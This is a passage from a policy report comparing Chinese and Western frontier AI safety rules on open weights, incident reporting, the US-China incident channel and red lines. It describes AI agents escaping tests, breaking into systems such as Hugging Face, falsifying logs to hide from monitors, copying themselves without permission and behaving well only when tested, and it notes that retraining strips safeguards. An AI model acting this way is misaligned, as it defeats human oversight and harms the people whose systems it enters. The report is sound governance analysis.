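OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any of its models became "Critical". In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Its coverage of the earlier stages reflects the summer's events, which showed that a model can do damage before it is released.

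### When a competitor's model lowers the requirement

Chinese and Western documents also agree that the safeguards a model needs can depend on what other models are available. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google considers whether public models with the same abilities have weaker safeguards. If Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning, it must explain it in its risk reports.

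Tse and colleagues apply the same idea to open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a release that exceeds the best closed models, standard testing for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them.

This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. It works less well over a series of releases. If ten releases each raised the risk of an attack by 10%, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reviewing the cumulative trend. The clauses also mean that a careless open release in one country could justify weaker safeguards by developers in the other.

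### Why most safeguards fail once weights are public

Most of the safeguards above work only when users access the model through its developer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer.

| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer can see harmful requests and block them | The developer sees nothing |
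| Account bans and identity checks | A banned user loses access | Users need no account |
| Later fixes | One update protects everyone | Old copies remain, and each user decides whether to update |
| Training to refuse | An attacker has to trick the model | An attacker can retrain the model to comply |
| Filtering training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | The model still lacks it, unless someone adds it |

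TC260 makes two of these points in version 3.0: others can remove an open model's safeguards, and no one can update every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticizes closed models because they are hard to audit from outside and users cannot adjust their safeguards, which it also considers poor at handling context. It therefore does not treat either type as the safe choice.

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself could generate, undid its safety training. A company that retrains a model for its own purposes can also weaken the safeguards by accident, even with harmless data.

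Retraining the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, which limits who can do it. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, and then anyone with the hardware to run it can use it.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make from it. They set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and they allow full release in the green zone only if even a maliciously retrained copy would pose an acceptable risk. OpenAI's policy partly overlaps with this approach. It treats publishing weights as a change that may need a new assessment, and suggests that testers retrain the model if its weights will be public.

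The companies' policies lead to different results for a model above a threshold. Google may publish the weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under Anthropic's industry recommendations, a developer should show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It is hard to see how a developer could show this and also publish the weights.

The Shanghai framework's yellow-zone safeguards were difficult to apply from the start. In 2025, Liu and colleagues called for closer monitoring and controlled deployment of models in the yellow zone. But most of the models they had tested were possible yellow-zone cases in biology, and most were open-weight, so nobody could control the deployment of some of them any longer. The companion framework of November 2026 addresses this problem by moving the yellow-zone safeguards to before release.

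### Filtering training data, and Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a model never learned an ability, a user cannot unlock it by removing the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, citing studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can give the model the missing information through a search tool or a document, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

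Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep, so filtering may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. The scores don't measure how quickly someone could restore the lost skill by retraining the model on cyberattack material. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone has been able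 to try since then.

Moonshot and OpenAI responded to the same danger in almost opposite ways. OpenAI kept Astra's hacking skill but restricted who could use it, while Moonshot slightly reduced its own model's hacking skill and then released the model to everyone.

Another approach is to make safeguards so hard to train away that removing them takes nearly as many resources as training a new model. Researchers have not managed this reliably. Some "unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, only hide it. Attackers have recovered the knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

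### Staged release, and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's potential for misuse. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

During the early stages, Z.ai could still monitor use, ban accounts and change the model. Partners could look for flaws the model could exploit and fix some before attackers had the model. Under the companion framework, a developer whose model is in the yellow zone releases it this way or restricts it to approved users. OpenAI's limits on Astra served the same purpose, but OpenAI could keep them in place indefinitely.

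The benefit depends on how much time the stages provide. Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks, which is short compared with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail closed ones in cyber skill by four to seven months. Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example, but Z.ai helped write their framework, so this is partly a company's description of its own conduct. The release does show that a leading Chinese developer was willing to hold back weights because of a dangerous ability, though no Chinese rule required it to.

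### China's draft export controls

A government could also control the export of model weights. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, October 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that it expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

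The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, because licensing cannot undo their release. But the draft is least strict about the form of export that is hardest to control, which weakens it as a safety measure. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign client's servers might need a full licence, while one that publishes similar weights worldwide would face a simpler process. The exemption could therefore encourage companies to publish their weights.

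Simplified licensing might still let Chinese officials examine a powerful model before its weights become public. That would matter for safety only if they asked about dangerous abilities, and the draft sorts exports by type of technology, not by capability test results.

### The arguments for and against open release

Tse and colleagues make the fullest Chinese case for openness. They argue that researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which a company's interface usually does not allow. Independent testers can attack it with the tools a criminal would use. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and developers can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can run a model on their own systems and depend less on a few closed providers. TC260's complaint that closed models are hard to audit supports part of this case.

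Both Chinese and Western sources support these arguments and the objections to them. The framework takes much of its evidence from international research, including the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Google's policy allows for the same conclusion. The objections have support in Chinese documents, since TC260 and Z.ai both describe safeguards that users can strip out. Commercial interests also affect the debate, since Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models.

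The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can't undo an open release, but can still release a closed model later. Waiting therefore keeps both options available when the developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Supporters of openness reply that waiting also has drawbacks, because defenders and researchers go without the model in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues would settle the matter partly by "societal resilience", or how much harm a society can withstand. A country whose DNA suppliers screen their orders, for example, could tolerate a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. But published weights reach every country at once, so the limit might have to be based on what the least prepared country can withstand.

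The framework also excludes loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is questionable, because OpenAI relies on live monitoring to stop Astra if it acts without permission, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without that monitoring. The framework itself warns that a flaw in one open model, such as an ability to deceive monitoring, can spread to many products built on it.

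Giving vetted researchers access to the weights would provide much of the outside scrutiny without a public release. It would do less for a hospital that needs to keep its data in-house, or for a foreign government that worries that an American or Chinese supplier could cut it off.

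## Reporting and warning of serious AI incidents

When safeguards fail, the people who could limit the damage often work for another company or government. California, New York, the EU and China all require quick reporting of serious incidents, with deadlines of hours in China and mostly days in the Western rules. California and the EU require developers to report what their models did, while China requires network operators to report what happened to their networks, whether or not AI was the cause.

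### What counts, who reports and how fast

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, to New York State | Text nearly identical to California's | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
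| EU Code of Practice | Developers that follow the code, to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators, to regulators and in some cases the police | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most other operators |
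| China's national emergency plan (2025) | Mainly government bodies | AI security, on a list of many hazards | None specific to AI |
| TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI (2025) | Service providers | Ten categories of incident, four levels of severity | Advisory |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Developers, providers and users | Describes risks, including agents that escape | Advisory |

California defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer must report death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model, as well as any harm caused by a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Only this last category requires a report before a model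 has caused harm. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which might include incidents that fall outside the definition.

The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm and start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Zhang and colleagues point out that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report. The AI Act still requires developers that have not signed the code to report serious incidents without undue delay.

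China's internet regulator put its cybersecurity incident measures into effect in November 2025. They cover nearly any organisation that runs a network in China, and they apply at a much lower level of harm than California's law. The measures class an incident as "relatively major" if it leaks one million people's personal data or causes a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The financial threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk is $1 billion.

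China's documents on AI emergencies are more general. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. In February 2025, the national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. The listing shows that the leadership takes the subject seriously, but it doesn't specify which events developers should report.

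TC260's September 2025 guidelines give practical guidance on AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with models. They recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for public chatbots, also calls for providers to have an emergency plan.

Chinese agencies have already issued public warnings about an AI agent, OpenClaw. The open-source agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, poor configuration or a hostile takeover. In March, China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or core business data. Regulators then restricted the agent's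 use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues consider the episode far short of a catastrophe, but it suggests that Chinese authorities can send a warning through their own system within weeks.

### An agent breaks out of its test

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new agent can hack. The agent runs on a model that the developer already sells in the United States and the EU, and that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet, logs in to an online retailer's system with a stolen password and copies the records of two million customers. The developer and the retailer both discover this at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Nobody is hurt, and the retailer stays open.

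If the retailer's network is in China, the retailer has until 1 p.m. that day to tell the provincial internet regulator, because the leak affects more than one million people. An operator of critical infrastructure would have until 10 a.m. But the retailer may know only that somebody copied its data. The duty to report doesn't clearly extend to the developer unless the incident also harmed the developer's own network. TC260's guidelines would advise a Chinese developer to grade the incident and respond to it. Framework 3.0 describes an escape much like this one but sets no deadline.

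Under the European code, the developer would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach by Saturday. If the agent had entered a power company's system and caused serious and irreversible disruption, the report would be due on Wednesday.

California might never receive a report, because nobody died, the damage is far below $1 billion, and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is not necessarily deception. If the agent also falsified its logs to hide its exit from the developer's monitors, the company would have to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If so, the report would be due 15 days after the discovery. The 24-hour rule would apply if, for example, the agent had entered a hospital's system and changed drug doses.

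From January 2027, New York's similar wording would raise the same doubts as California's, but a report would be due by Thursday morning.

A Western retailer would have its own duties under data-breach laws. The EU's privacy regulation, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the authorities. The fastest reports in either system may therefore describe an ordinary data theft, while the developer, which knows an AI agent was responsible, may report later or not at all. An official would have to combine the two accounts to see what had happened.

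The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was a real case of this kind. TC260, the Chinese committee, relied on industry reports for the similar break-in described in framework 3.0, so it seems to have learned of such cases from public disclosure, without any official warning between governments.

In another case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a foreign government system, Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Australia is an American ally, but officials in Beijing who found an American model inside a Chinese ministry's system might well assume that Washington had sent it.

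### Fitting safety policies into China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues want China to handle serious AI incidents through its existing emergency response system. The country has used the four phases of its Emergency Response Law for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics, and TC260's guidelines for generative AI follow the same phases. Zhang and colleagues would fit frontier safety policies into these phases, mostly before an emergency begins, and compare the policies to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

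To prevent and prepare for incidents, each developer would adopt a frontier safety policy. Companies would share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and expected jumps in ability. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Developers and the authorities would set up a dedicated line for reporting incidents and agree on standard tests so that both can interpret the results.

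In the monitoring and early warning phase, developers would regularly test their models to measure uplift, sometimes with human volunteers, and watch for suspicious requests from users. Companies that rent out computing power would look for signs that a model was copying itself across their machines. Zhang and colleagues compare this phase to the work of China's earthquake agency, which monitors the ground continuously so it can warn people before the worst shaking arrives.

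After an incident, the developer would fix the fault if it could, restrict or suspend access to the model, including for its own staff, and report to the authorities or the public. It could also call in outside experts it had already vetted. Computing providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway model needed. Companies have taken small steps of this kind. In February 2024, for instance, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after finding a fault.

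**Recovery and reconstruction.** The developer would investigate without assigning blame, because engineers are more honest about mistakes when they do not expect punishment. It would then revise its safety policy and join other companies and government agencies in running exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

To make this compulsory, regulators would add two requirements to chatbot registration. Providers already submit documents on their training data, labelling methods and monitoring plans. They would also submit a safety policy with several thresholds above the model's present ability. Providers already test for the 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025, and would add tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps those that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses. Regulators could let each provider choose its own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards themselves.

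The plan would be fairly easy for China to adopt because it needs no new agency and could begin before the national legislature passes an AI law. But developers must register only before a public launch, and the agents that entered Hugging Face were still in testing. To cover such cases, regulators would have to require registration at the start of training or internal use.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that safety policies work best for foreseen, measurable dangers and contribute little to response and recovery, and that companies that audit themselves may underreport. A blameless investigation is also hard to reconcile with a regulator that can punish the company, so the European principle on admissions would be worth copying in China.

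### The channel agreed in Washington

None of these rules requires a company or an agency to warn a foreign government. The United States and China have begun to address this. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

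In talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Chinese officials were more guarded. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm that China had agreed to a hotline, its spokesman referred the question to other departments, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？外交部回应* (2026).

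Both governments announced the agreement at the end of the visit, in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" instead of "SI", and "in November 2026" instead of "by November 2026".

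"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement did not report this. The difference could matter when officials define the channel's purpose, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the channel would cover no incident that has happened so far.

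Neither statement gave much more detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese text as one page that was light on details, and that page also covered trade and military communications. The American fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would tell the other.

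The two governments also seem to want different things from the arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has argued for broad multilateral cooperation, including ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping AI under human control. On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new mechanism mostly reflected the narrower American approach. The spokesman replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through channels such as the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Eastmoney's *中美人工智能对话机制更多体现美方思路？外交部回应* (2026).

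### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

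The exchange on testing could be the more useful part. British, American and Chinese testers already use some of the same benchmarks, and officials who understood each other's methods would be better able to judge whether a warning was serious. But China's public summary did not list the work areas that Bessent described, so his list may reflect American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

A week after the speech, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

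Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

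The most specific result concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. None of these accounts of the meeting mentions progress on the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In October, the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date or confirm that senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). A photo caption in Abiri's 24 November column for Caixin magazine, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. No announcement of a meeting or its results was known as of 5 December, although officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again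 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why warnings are easier to agree on than limits

A promise to warn of incidents does not restrict what either country can build. A limit on AI development might make one side's leading company stop work while its rival caught up, and officials would first have to agree on a test and a passing score. They can discuss what happened in an incident without agreeing on how dangerous the model might become. A warning channel is therefore acceptable even to a US administration that rejects international control of AI.

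A warning also benefits both countries. The recipient can look for the intruder and protect similar systems, and the sender lowers the chance of retaliation for something it did not order. According to a paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, major powers that already distrust each other could easily interpret an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

The governments have agreed so easily partly because they left "serious" undefined. If each used its own domestic rules, China might send a warning about a leak of a million customer records, while American officials waited for deaths or a billion dollars in damage. American officials would soon tire of China's alerts, and Chinese officials would not understand why they received none.

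Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. American developers may take up to 15 days to report an incident to California, which can then pass the information to the federal government. Chinese regulators should hear within hours, but the report may come from a victim that doesn't know an AI agent was involved. A channel for swift warnings would need faster reports from developers in both countries.

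Even a well-informed government would have reasons to withhold information about incidents. It is unlikely to volunteer that a military or intelligence system was involved in an accident. Details of a failed test could reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and admitting that a model's weights had been stolen would show that a leading laboratory was poorly protected. Bessent has publicly called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", so officials in Beijing might expect any warning they sent to be used to accuse them. It would be even harder to check that the reports are complete.

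Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That could work for the hypothetical break-in. If the agent had used an unknown flaw in common software, a full warning would let the other government break into any computer running that software until its maker released a patch. A brief message could leave out the flaw and say that an agent had escaped, that nobody had ordered the attack, and that it had reached certain named systems. This would still give the other side a reason not to retaliate.

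## Whether the overlap could support shared red lines

A red line here is a limit that several parties agree no one may cross. Chinese and Western scientists have drafted such limits together since 2024, and the US and Chinese governments have accepted one on nuclear weapons. Most of the other proposals are harder to adopt, partly because some current models may already exceed the proposed limits.

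### What scientists and governments have proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, produced a joint list in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five limits:

1. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This includes building new systems at least as capable as itself.
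2. It must not act to gain undue power or influence.
3. It must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
5. It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

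The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research also signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Chinese officials who met the group the next day "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS.

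At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls. According to Concordia AI, they called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable global red lines on behaviour, and research into systems that are safe by design. This time the signatories included a researcher from Anthropic and the head of the AI institute at CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank.

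A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the group's statement. The statement recommends setting thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay release, and putting them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The scientists gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination.

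The clearest limit the two governments have accepted is that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The agreement concerns the decision to use the weapons, so it does not rule out AI in early-warning systems or as an adviser to commanders. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts went further, calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

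The broadest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but no such agreement was known as of 5 December 2026. The organisers chose not to endorse specific red lines, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. Z.ai signed as a company. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, although OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals.

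In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. China had signalled interest in something similar in September 2025, when its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged major powers at the UN Security Council to cooperate against terrorist and criminal misuse of AI, according to AI Safety in China.

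Neither government is known to have published terms for the protocol. Its main difficulty is likely to be open-weight models, because nobody can keep a published model away from terrorists. Exempting such models would leave a large gap. The two governments could instead restrict when developers may publish weights, which would affect Chinese companies most.

### Banning an ability, a behaviour or a use

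Suppose a model can break into a power company's network. If a red line forbids the ability, no developer may have that model, even if it refuses every harmful request. If the line forbids the behaviour, the developer may keep the model as long as it never breaks in on its own. If the line forbids the use, the person who orders the attack is at fault.

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes harmful uses by people from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025, adds capabilities as a third category. Some texts blur these categories. The Global Call, for instance, defines a system's behaviours as what it "can do", which is closer to a capability.

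Bans on abilities are the hardest to agree on because the same ability often has good uses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that they used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A ban on hacking ability could have made that model unavailable too. It would also require a country to give up an ability that its rival might secretly keep.

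Bans on behaviour are easier to agree on, since neither government gains from a model that ignores its operators. However, such a ban still allows dangerous models to exist, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

Governments know how to ban uses of AI, as the nuclear agreement shows. Each leader made a promise about his own military, so they didn't have to agree on a test for any model. But such promises will not stop terrorists. To do that, governments would have to regulate what developers build and release, which brings back the disagreement over model abilities.

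The scientists' own position has shifted from limiting capabilities to limiting actions. Three of the five Beijing limits forbid a system from being "able to" do something, while the Shanghai statement of 2025 concerns actions that AI must never take. The newer wording should be easier for governments to accept, but it gives less protection against a capable model that someone steals or retrains.

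### Four candidates compared

| Candidate | Do both sides name it? | Can the limit be precise? | Can testers check it? | Have models crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Yes, in all seven main documents | Only with an agreed user, task and baseline | Yes, but good trials are slow | Possibly, if read literally |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes, though Anthropic has no threshold | Yes for the skill, less so for the damage | Yes, with tests that both sides already use | Yes, as an ability |
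| Self-replication without permission | Yes, though SB 53 covers it only indirectly | Yes, once "permission" has a definition | Yes, in simulations | In simulations; no known escape of this kind |
| AI research without human control | Yes, but many Chinese texts only warn of the outcome | Not yet | Only with a developer's internal records | Depends on what counts as control |

### Help with mass-casualty weapons

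The United States and China have both joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. A joint promise not to use AI to make them would therefore add little new law, but it could be a useful first step. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

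A limit on the models themselves is harder to write. The Beijing text forbids a system from "substantially" increasing people's ability to design such weapons, but it doesn't specify which people or what they would use without the system. The London scientists reported that, in controlled studies, models gave substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone. By mid-2025, models could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. A strict reader could conclude that existing models have crossed the Beijing line.

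A more cautious reader would reply that a protocol is a long way from a weapon, because the hardest steps are physical. Both readings are reasonable, which is a serious problem for a red line. Negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by specifying the user, the task and the comparison. For example, they could forbid a model that makes people without laboratory training much more likely to grow a listed type of pathogen than a search engine does. Testers could use a harmless substitute organism, but a trial with volunteers might take months, and a newer model could be released before it ended.

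Many Chinese texts would also have to change, since they still treat weapons knowledge mainly as forbidden content. The Shanghai framework's red line on "lowering barriers" is the best starting point on the Chinese side.

Chemical weapons may be easier to deal with than biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body, which began listing possible misuses of AI in a report in March 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such body.

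### Autonomous cyberattack

Testers can measure this ability better than the other three. The damage is harder to define, because Chinese and Californian rules set very different financial thresholds. The Beijing scientists' statement refers only to "serious financial losses", which could fit either threshold.

A red line that bans the ability itself comes too late, because OpenAI's Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have already shown that ability in tests. Companies in both countries would have to withdraw models already in use, and nobody could withdraw K3's published weights.

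A rule on release is more realistic. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. This would include agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The London scientists similarly wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access and delay wider release while they fix the flaws.

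OpenAI's limits on Astra and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 are precedents for this in the United States and China. Both were voluntary, but negotiators could start from something developers have already done.

Neither government is likely to give up its own cyber operations. The London statement and Bessent's proposed protocol both avoid that problem by focusing on non-state actors. A similar agreement would not address the risk of AI-enabled attacks between states.

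### Self-replication without permission

Unauthorised self-replication is the most promising candidate for a shared red line if the line forbids a behaviour. Companies can prevent their models from copying themselves without permission and give up nothing they want to sell, and governments have good reason to fear a copy that no longer follows orders. Chinese and European documents already name the danger.

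Permission needs a careful definition because agents often start other agents in ordinary work. Suppose a user tells an agent to finish a large job overnight, and it starts 20 copies of itself on rented servers. The user approved the job but may not have considered copies. Negotiators could count copies as violations only if they run outside the computers the operator has authorised, or if the operator cannot find and shut them down. The overnight agent would then cross the red line if it opened a new server account by itself, but not if it used an approved one.

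Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have shown one way to test this by putting 21 models in two situations that might lead a model to copy itself without being told to. One was a sudden heavy load on the system, and the other was a cut to the model's operating resources. They separated the process into four stages: recognising a need to act, deciding to copy, making the copy, and checking that it had achieved its purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

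The same laboratory had put most models in the green zone for self-replication in July 2025. Both results can be correct, because a model's behaviour depends on the test scenario and its zone depends on the threshold the researchers choose. A shared red line would need to specify the scenario, the threshold, and whether a copy made inside a sealed test counts as a breach or a warning. Treating it as a warning would be wiser, since developers might otherwise avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem.

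### AI research without human control

Both sides have stated this danger clearly, but the experts in The Future Society's discussion pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, and that the process is continuous. Any red line would therefore fall at a somewhat arbitrary point within normal work.

One proposal from that discussion would ban systems that update their own weights in real time. An engineer could check for this fairly easily, but the ban would miss the more likely route to rapid progress. AI agents can write the code, run the experiments and design the next model, which people then train in the usual way, without any model changing its own weights.

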